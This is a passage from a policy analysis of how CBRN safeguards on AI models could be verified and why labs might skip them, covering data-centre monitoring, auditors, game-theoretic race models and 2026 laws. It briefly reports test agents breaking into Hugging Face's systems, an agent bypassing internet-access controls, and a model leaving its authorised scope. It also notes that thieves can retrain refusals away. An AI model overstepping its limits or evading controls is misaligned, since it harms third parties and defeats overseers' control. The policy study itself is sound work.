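Nobody can prove the fifth claim by inspecting known data centres, since a copy of the model might be somewhere else. The best available evidence is that the model could not have left them. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the parameters in a few closely monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop the lab's own staff from removing them. They also suggest encrypting the model so that only particular chips can decrypt it, though someone who extracted a chip's secret key could defeat this.

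A more speculative idea is to keep a small but essential part of the model, such as one layer, in a monitored data centre. Every other site running the model would have to send part of its calculation there, so no copy could run unnoticed. This fails if someone steals that part or trains a replacement.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Eight H200 chips fit in a single server and have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, barely enough for a one-terabyte model. At $4 per chip-hour, they would cost about $23,000 a month. Baker and colleagues' scheme would probably not detect one server.

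### Three cases

A closed model in one company's data centres is the most favourable case. The company holds the parameters and knows which servers run them, so a verifier could check the first four claims and collect good evidence on the fifth. The difficulty is telling misuse from legitimate work. After Anthropic discovered its gap, it had another model reread the contractor traffic, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. According to Constantin, 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. An outside verifier without access to staff and project records would have struggled to separate those 62 from the others.

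**A stolen or copied model.** After a theft, the first four claims may all remain true of the original without applying to the copy. The thief doesn't have to run the classifier and can remove the refusals by retraining. Monitoring still helps beforehand, because a tap that records outgoing traffic may reveal a large transfer, but it can't recover a stolen model.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without taking its parameters through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of trying to replicate Claude's capabilities, and that one distillation case involved its most powerful models. A distilled model has new parameters, so comparing hashes would not identify it as a copy. A classifier on the original model should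 keep the most hazardous answers out of the copy's training data, but the copy could still learn general biology and reasoning, and the copy's developer would have to add its own safeguards.

**An open-weight model retrained on rented chips.** The third, fourth and fifth claims lose their meaning once anyone can download the model, because there is no single service to inspect and the design allows for unguarded copies. The first claim keeps some value, since a developer could still prove that it had filtered the training data. The second keeps its value only if the tester also tries to undo the safeguards. Retraining can be a very small job. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it takes nearly 10 chip-hours for a small language model. A company that rents out chips could check its customers' identities, but it would struggle to tell that job from the many harmless ones of the same size.

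OpenAI ran a demanding version of the second test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It said it had filtered CBRN material from the training data, and it retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model. Public evidence about Chinese developers is weaker. In February 2025 Amodei said that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's test of bioweapons information and had no blocks at all, but he runs a competing company and did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested. Neither report is good evidence about models from late 2026.

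Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag applied to biology, open models would have matched Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its stronger protections, by about September 2025. A classifier on a closed model would then keep a given level of ability away from unscreened users for only about four months. Classifiers would still be useful on the developer's newest model, which would be ahead again. But four months is an average across general abilities, and an open model trained on well-filtered data could lag much further in virology than in programming.

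### Auditors inside the lab and tests from outside

A government could do without much of the monitoring equipment by putting people inside the lab. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the team would cost $1.5 million a year, about half a percent of the highest first-year estimate for monitoring a large data centre.

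Outside tests cost even less. A tester can open ordinary accounts, send prompts that look hazardous and record which ones the service blocks. The results are reasonable evidence of how the safeguard worked on those accounts that day.

| Claim | Data-centre monitoring | Auditors inside the lab | Tests from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data and training | Strong evidence, if the verifier can repeat the training exactly | Good evidence from records and interviews, if the records are honest | None |
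| Passed a CBRN test | Shows which model took the test and its score | Can also judge whether the test was a good one | Shows how the public version responds, but not what it knows |
| Same model in service | Settles it by comparing hashes | Settles it when they check | Weak evidence for closed models |
| Classifier on every exchange | Settles it for recorded traffic | Can look for routes that bypass the classifier | Covers only the accounts tested |
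| No unguarded copy | Covers only known sites | Can assess the lab's security | May find copies on public offer |

Auditors have an advantage wherever the risk depends on how a company works. Apollo Research gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of a model. The failure with Anthropic's contractors was a gap in this coverage, and an auditor with a list of every route to the model could have compared it with the classifier's logs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors try to confirm or disprove specific claims by the developer. The proposal concerns models that secretly work against their developers, but the same approach would suit the five claims here.

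Outside reviewers have already used non-public material to challenge a lab's conclusions. Anthropic gave METR such material to review part of its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. That review did not cover CBRN weapons, where outsiders have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish, according to CNA. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove narrowly defined details. But METR can't see the model's architecture or customer data, so it can't read real exchanges to check how well the classifier works.

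The labs also choose their auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that auditors should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that these agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. No law required either company to admit auditors, and a lab under commercial pressure could reduce or end their access.

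## When a lab gains by skipping safeguards

A lab pays the whole cost of a CBRN safeguard but bears only part of the harm that the safeguard prevents. Most victims of an attack would be neither the lab's customers nor its shareholders. The harm to them is an externality, and it can be far larger than the lab's own losses.

A company 20 times the size of the one in the earlier example would spend $20 billion a year on inference and take in $40 billion in revenue. At 5% of inference costs, classifiers would cost it $1 billion a year. An attack that killed 7 million people, the confirmed toll of COVID-19, would cause a loss of $7 trillion even if each life were valued at only $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use. Anthropic (2026) lists a funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If a company worth that much lost a tenth of its value after the attack, it would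 bear $96.5 billion, or 1.4% of the harm.

On these assumptions, the public gains from the classifiers if they cut the yearly chance of such an attack by more than about 0.014 percentage points. The company gains only if they cut it by more than one percentage point, over 70 times as much. If the true reduction lies between those figures, a company that considered only its own losses from an attack would skip classifiers that benefit the public overall. Even the risk of bankruptcy would not make the two thresholds equal, since shareholders can lose only what the company is worth. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies may therefore give too little weight to rare catastrophes.

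### The prisoner's dilemma

The externality would exist even with only one lab. Competition adds a second problem, the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei fears. He credits some other companies with installing classifiers and worries that companies may remove them "over time", but he does not claim that any has.

In a hypothetical example with two labs, each safeguard costs the lab that installs it 50 and spares each lab an expected loss of 30. The rival benefits too because an attack using either lab's model could bring harsh rules and public distrust on the whole industry. The table shows each lab's gain compared with neither installing a safeguard, with Lab A's gain first.

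| | Lab B installs | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A installs | 10, 10 | −20, 30 |
| Lab A skips | 30, −20 | 0, 0 |

If both labs install a safeguard, each gains 30 from its own and 30 from its rival's, pays 50, and ends up with 10. If only Lab A installs one, it gains 30, pays 50 and loses 20, while Lab B gains 30 and pays nothing. Lab A therefore does better by skipping the safeguard, whether or not Lab B installs one: it gets 30 instead of 10 if Lab B installs, and 0 instead of −20 if Lab B skips. Lab B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 0, although each would have had 10 if both had installed.

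A lab still gains by skipping its safeguard even when it has proof that its rival has installed one, so such proof doesn't solve this problem. A penalty of more than 20 for skipping would solve it. If inspectors caught only half of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

Labs also make this choice repeatedly, so they can punish each other for skipping safeguards. Suppose each lab installs them until its rival first skips them, then never installs them again. Skipping then earns 30 once and nothing afterwards, while installing earns 10 in every round. If a lab values each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before, installing is worth 10 / (1 − *δ*) in total, which exceeds 30 when *δ* is above two thirds.

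The threat weakens if lapses stay hidden. Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors for 11 months. If a rival took that long to notice a lapse, installing safeguards would be profitable only for a lab that valued a dollar 11 months away at more than two thirds of a dollar today. Most companies would, but a lab that expected to win the race within a year might not. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very fast progress leaves companies fewer chances to reward or punish one another.

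### When the safeguard is cheap

Now suppose the safeguard costs 10 and everything else stays the same.

| | Lab B installs | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A installs | 50, 50 | 20, 30 |
| Lab A skips | 30, 20 | 0, 0 |

Lab A now gains by installing the safeguard whether or not Lab B does. It gets 50 instead of 30 if Lab B installs it, and 20 instead of 0 if Lab B doesn't. The labs are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, although Lab A still gives Lab B a benefit of 30 for nothing. A lab installs the safeguard whenever the cost is below its own saving of 30. If the cost is between 30 and 60, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 60, even a binding deal to install would leave both labs worse off, though the public might still want the safeguard.

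Labs may disagree about how much a safeguard saves them. If Lab B thinks an attack is so unlikely that the safeguard saves it only 5, it will refuse to pay even 10. Lab A will still install the safeguard, and the industry will end up with some labs that screen requests and others that don't. Amodei describes a similar mix. The uplift trials don't settle such disagreements, and Anthropic admits that its uncertainty about biological risk has weakened its case for industry-wide action.

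The dilemma can also return if safeguards drive customers away. Suppose the safeguard refuses so many harmless questions that business worth 25 moves from a lab that installs it to one that skips it. Lab A would then get 55 by skipping while Lab B installs, compared with 50 if both installed. If Lab A installed alone, it would lose 5. A safeguard that is cheap to run can still be too expensive to adopt alone if it drives biologists to a rival.

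### When attackers choose the weakest model

Both examples assume that each safeguard prevents some harm by itself. But an attacker who can use either lab's model will choose the one without a safeguard. Suppose each safeguard again costs 50, and each lab faces a loss of 60 that they avert only if both install safeguards.

| | Lab B installs | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A installs | 10, 10 | −50, 0 |
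| Lab A skips | 0, −50 | 0, 0 |

Lab A now wants to do whatever Lab B does. If Lab B installs safeguards, Lab A gets 10 by installing them and 0 by skipping them. If Lab B skips them, Lab A wastes 50 by installing them. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

Assurance matters more than punishment here, because a lab that is confident in its rival has no reason to cheat. Askell and colleagues give a general formula for how much confidence it needs. Let *p* be the chance that the rival cooperates, which here means installing. A lab should cooperate if

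*p·a* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *a* is its gain if both cooperate, *b* its gain if it cooperates alone, *c* its gain if it defects while the rival cooperates, and *d* its gain if both defect. With the figures in the table, the condition is 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must exceed 5/6, or about 83%. If the safeguard cost 10 instead of 50, the lab would need only a 17% chance that its rival would install.

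The more rivals a lab has, the more confident it must be that each will use the safeguard. With five rivals who decide independently, it would have to be about 96% confident in each if the safeguard cost 50, and 70% confident in each if it cost 10. An open-weight model of equal ability with no effective safeguards would have the same effect as a rival that is certain to skip the safeguard.

A less guarded rival can catch up quickly. According to an article in Lawfare, an American national security publication, the much smaller Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched the results of OpenAI's o1 model within months and let anyone download its own model. The article notes that the matched abilities were general reasoning skills and posed little specific risk.

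Real attackers probably fall between the two assumptions. Someone who plans for months has time to compare models, while others may use the model they already pay for. The scientists Anthropic banned in September 2026 over possible bioweapons work had chosen a model with classifiers. A safeguard on one lab's model can therefore be useful even when other labs have none, but it is more useful when they all have one.

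### Which of these games fits the measured costs

Refusal training and data filtering seem inexpensive. Refusal training can take minutes of computing, and the filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested used less than 1% of training compute. A small improvement in a lab's reputation or legal position would cover these costs, provided that the training did not damage the model's other abilities.

It is harder to tell whether a lab gains by skipping classifiers. At 1% of inference spending, they would cost the large company in the earlier calculation $200 million a year. Avoiding its own losses from an attack would cover that only if the classifiers cut the yearly chance of a disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points, and nobody has shown that they do. However, as in the earlier example, 1% of the company's business is worth about as much as the classifiers cost, so they could pay for themselves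 by reassuring customers who account for that share.

The case for a prisoner's dilemma over classifiers is therefore weaker than the 5% figure suggests, at least for a large lab with a reputation to protect. Amodei's argument applies better to a small lab with thin margins, or to any lab whose managers doubt the risk exists. It also applies better to measures that cost much more than classifiers, such as security against the most capable states or a long halt in development.

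For models that an unguarded rival has already matched, the assurance game fits best, and a low cost is not enough to persuade a lab to install a safeguard. In the example, even a safeguard that cost 1 would be wasted if the rival was certain to skip its own. A lab would then install one only for other reasons, such as deterring careless attackers or satisfying customers.

### Delay and the race to be first

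Delay affects a lab differently from a cost per request, because it holds up the whole product.

The smaller company in the earlier example has $1 billion in inference costs and $2 billion in revenue. If it expects each new model to raise its revenue by 20%, or $400 million a year, a two-week delay would cost it about $15 million. Four such delays a year would cost about $62 million, compared with $10 million to $50 million for classifiers at 1% to 5% of inference costs. The estimate for delay would be too high if most customers waited for the new model, and too low if they signed long contracts with a rival.

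The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That fits the view that labs feel pressure to avoid delays, though better automated tests can also shorten a review without weakening it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

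A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team has the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s·e* to it, so it gains *ε·s·e*/*μ*. But it also accepts a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

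*s* = *μ* / (*e·n*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity lower safety, while a larger *μ* raises it, because skill then matters more than haste.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
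|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when they would gain by cutting safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, while one that is 1 ahead takes every precaution.

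For CBRN safeguards, *μ* may be much larger than 2. In the worked example of training, safeguards added about 15 days. If chance and skill spread the labs' finishing dates over 120 days, *μ* is 120/15, or 8. With five labs at full enmity, the formulas give a disaster risk of 2% if each lab knows only its own capability and 27% if all capabilities are public. The second figure is more relevant, since labs publish test scores and can try one another's models.

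These percentages are easier to interpret as the average share of precautions that the winner gives up. In this example, 27% would be about four of the 15 days, so a lab would be tempted to shorten a test but would still keep most of its precautions. The percentages are not forecasts of a biological attack, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

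In the model, there is also a single prize, and only the winner's safety matters. But companies release a series of AI models, and an attacker might use the one that came third. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, and acknowledge that this may be wrong. The first company can tie customers in and secure scarce chips and staff, but later ones can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite an argument that late entrants often have the greater advantage.

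Askell and colleagues recommend openness to build trust, which in an assurance game depends on labs knowing about each other's safeguards. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' result, which concerns the harm from labs knowing about each other's capabilities. A verifier could support trust and avoid that harm by confirming that a rival's classifier was in place without revealing how good the rival's next model was.

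### Customers, courts and reputation

Companies in other industries also gain by reaching the market early, yet drug makers seldom compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues attribute this mainly to regulation, liability and customers, which make selling unsafe products expensive. They identify five conditions that favour cooperation: trust in rivals, a large gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a rival's cooperation, and a large loss when no one cooperates.

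Reputation could change several of these at once. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose business worth 25 moves to the lab that installs the safeguard when its rival doesn't. A lab that installs alone now earns 5 instead of losing 20, and a lab that skips the safeguard while its rival installs it earns 5 instead of 30. Installing becomes the better choice for each lab whatever its rival does, although the safeguard still costs 50.

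But customers can't be relied on to press labs for CBRN safeguards. Drivers want good brakes for their own safety, but a programmer who uses a chatbot gets almost no personal protection from its bioweapons classifier. Customers also can't easily judge whether the classifier works, and Askell and colleagues expect buyers to be poorly informed about AI safety in general. Large businesses may care more, since they would not want to depend on a supplier that a scandal could shut down. Nobody seems to have measured how much business a lab gains or loses through its CBRN safeguards.

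Liability is a limited deterrent to skipping safeguards. Victims would have to show that a particular model had contributed to the attack, which would be difficult if the attacker had also used textbooks, search engines and other models. Even if they succeeded, the damages could be more than the company could pay. A lawsuit is still a serious threat to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars to lose, and a lab that had removed a working classifier to save money would have trouble defending the decision.

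Pressure also comes from staff and investors, often in opposite directions. Askell and colleagues point out that employees care about what their company's products do, and treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to study a bad case. The newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded for safety has to act like a profit-maximiser to keep the funding it needs. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a public share sale, which could increase pressure from investors.

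Industry bodies have had mixed results enforcing standards themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because it works with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

### What labs have promised

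In 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would require before training or releasing more dangerous models. The company hoped for a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies. A simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict that labs would take on commitments that no law then required, though a lab gives up little until it has to act on those commitments.

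Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it made the change in anticipation of a race rather than in response to a particular rival.

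The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that a footnote already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They also report that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered costly measures. Dropping the pledge weakened that incentive.

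Anthropic kept its cheaper safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, commits the company to classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, whatever its competitors do. The company says it introduced its current protections against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs". But it now recommends security against theft by states only for the industry as a whole, and says the strongest measures might be impossible without collective action.

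This is what the examples with two labs predict. Anthropic pays for the safeguards that cost little and makes the expensive ones conditional on what its rivals do. But this is only one company's policy, and Anthropic revised it four times between February and July. Williams and Freund also note that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks from the categories it covers, without explanation. The commitment to keep classifiers covers only chemical and biological weapons.

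One of Anthropic's new commitments closely resembles the assurance game. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their overall protection and delay its own models until it can do so. But this applies only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and a model could be dangerous in biology long before it reaches that level. For safeguards generally, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better measure at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a release.

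Other labs' policies also take competition into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study by the British research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all considered risk relative to competitors' models. Each might therefore lower its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. The study appeared before Anthropic's February 2026 change.

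As in the assurance game, one lab's safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can turn to another model. The Frontier Model Forum makes the commercial argument that a fixed standard could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards. But GovAI points out that a lab would have to assess its rival's model and verify that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and it may lack the information to do so. A lab that wrongly suspected its rival could then weaken safeguards that the rival had matched.

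In April 2025 OpenAI attached four conditions to its version of the clause. It would adjust its requirements only after confirming that the risk had changed, announcing the adjustment, and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The fourth condition prevents OpenAI from matching a rival's weaker safeguards but lets it come close. If every lab had the same clause, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

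### The training pauses of 2026

Labs accepted delays in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to CBRN weapons. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

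OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September after an agent got past controls on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

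These decisions are evidence that a lab in a close race can sometimes stop. A two-week pause in training can cost more than running efficient classifiers for a year, and OpenAI paused without any agreement that its competitors would pause too. Anthropic's pause at about the same time may have made this easier, since it meant OpenAI would lose less ground to one of its closest rivals.

They are weaker evidence about CBRN safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, and OpenAI's agents carried it out, so OpenAI faced legal and political consequences whether or not it paused. A lab that quietly weakens a bioweapons classifier may see no harm for years. If an attack did follow, investigators might never establish which model the attacker used.

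## What one government can require at home and abroad

A lab that keeps a safeguard has less reason to fear its rivals if the law makes them keep it too. A government can impose four kinds of duty:

1. Disclose a safety plan. The lab publishes how it will assess and reduce the risk, then follows the plan. It chooses its own safeguards.
2. Submit to an audit. An outsider checks whether the lab followed its plan, and perhaps whether the plan is any good.
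3. Pass a test. The lab may offer a model only if the risk stays below some level, whatever safeguards it uses to achieve that.
4. Install a named safeguard. The lab must, for example, run a classifier on every exchange, even if it thinks the model doesn't need one.

The duties have different effects when a lab wants to switch off its CBRN classifier. The fourth forbids this outright, and the third forbids it if the model would then fail. The first two usually allow it if the lab is honest about what it has done.

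### What the laws of 2026 require

None of the main laws on advanced AI imposes the fourth duty. The table shows the law as of December 2026. The last column is an interpretation, because no court or regulator appears to have decided a case about a CBRN classifier.

| Law or agreement | Status | Main duty | Could a lab lawfully drop its CBRN classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks | Only if other measures kept the risk acceptable |
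| California's S.B. 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a plan and follow it | Yes, if it changed the plan and published its reason |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a plan and follow it | Yes, on similar terms |
| Illinois's S.B. 315 | Approved in 2026 | The same, plus an outside audit each year | Probably, though an auditor might report it |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | None in law | Yes |

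The European Union comes closest to requiring a classifier. Its AI Act applies its strictest duties to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the European AI Office can extend them to smaller models. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS. Every signatory to the code must assess a set of risks that includes CBRN weapons. The code lists filtering requests and answers as one example of a protection, alongside filtering training data and refusal training, and lets the developer choose.

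A signatory could therefore drop its classifier if it showed that the model had little dangerous knowledge. That would be hard for a model as capable in biology as Claude Fable 5. The code also requires outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already judged safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. The second exception could matter for CBRN weapons because few outside evaluators have the expertise and security arrangements to test for these risks. Developers that refuse to sign the code must still meet the Act's duties another way.

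The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the large company in the earlier examples, with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. Classifiers would cost that company between $200 million and $1 billion a year, so it would lose money by dropping them if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. If it had an even chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $600 million, which would deter it if classifiers cost $200 million a year but not if they cost $1 billion.

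American states rely mainly on disclosure. The main duties in S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Both laws cover CBRN weapons and define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A developer in California that dropped its classifier would have 30 days to publish its revised plan with a justification. It would break the law if it kept promising a classifier it no longer ran, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That fine alone is a weak deterrent, because the smaller company in the earlier examples, with $2 billion in revenue, would save $10 million to $50 million a year by dropping its classifiers. However, a court might count a long lapse as many violations, and the bad publicity could cost more than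 the fine.

California lawmakers passed an earlier, stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Earlier versions of S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act required outside audits, but the final versions did not. CSIS found that S.B. 53 now requires developers only to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. Illinois kept its audit requirement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that California legislators were advancing new audit measures in 2026. It also reports that OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill and recommended annual audits like those in Illinois, so at least one leading lab seems willing to accept required audits.

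These laws may cover fewer models than legislators intended. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by Epoch AI that only three models, all from xAI and OpenAI, exceed 10^26 operations, and that about 15 more fall between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the American laws would cover no model from Anthropic or Google. The estimates may be too low, since labs seldom publish how much compute they use. Anthropic acknowledged when it endorsed S.B. 53 that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

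### Voluntary promises in Washington

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday reports that participation is voluntary for developers. Three months later the government had still not published the procedure for these examinations, according to a letter from a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell how the procedure dealt with CBRN weapons.

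On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) groups into internal controls, audits and board oversight. The internal controls are to monitor models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The text does not name radiological or nuclear weapons.

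Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method. A signatory could switch off its classifier if its own staff and board committee thought the remaining controls were adequate. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, objects that companies also decide when a risk has become serious enough to act on. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he proposes that governments agree in advance on specific warning signs and on the response to each. One sign would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that previously required an expert. To detect this, he wants independent evaluators to test models before release.

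The US government has used compulsion at least once. CSIS reports that on 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It had become more concerned about such models after Mythos found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The directive shows that the government can quickly restrict access to a named model. But a ban by citizenship is poorly suited to preventing bioweapons, because it shuts out foreign vaccine researchers and leaves American attackers with access.

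The federal government has also tried to weaken the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which also reported the letter. None of these federal actions is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes, so the state laws remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

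Congress may now allow stricter state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, has since proposed a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes.

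### Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing

Anthropic published a proposal for federal law in June 2026. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that advanced models needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

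The proposal covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic (2026) would require them to do the following:

1. Test their models for four risks, namely biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three.
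2. Publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a report on the remaining risk.
3. Give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and to the unredacted reports. The evaluator publishes a review that says whether it agrees with the company's conclusions.
4. Answer to a government agency, which could seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

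The agency could act only on listed grounds, not on its own estimate of the risk. These grounds include a missing report, an evaluator with too little time or access, and a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards running. Anthropic suggests that the agency might also have to go to court for each remedy. These limits are meant to prevent officials from favouring or punishing particular companies, but they make the agency dependent on the quality of the evaluators. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate them and assign highly rated ones at random.

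The proposal is less like aviation law than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas Anthropic's detailed text requires regular evaluation but does not make a company wait for an evaluator's approval before each release. An evaluator might discover a danger only after customers had used the model for months, and by then nobody could recall an open-weight model.

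A company could still drop its classifier. If it released a new model with weaker protection than a comparable earlier one, it would have to explain this in a system card. If it removed the classifier from a model already in service, the change might not become known until the next risk report, up to six months later. The agency could then act if the company or the evaluator concluded that the risk was significant. The proposal therefore belongs mostly to the third kind of duty, though its test has no fixed pass mark. The proposal also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which S.B. 53 covers.

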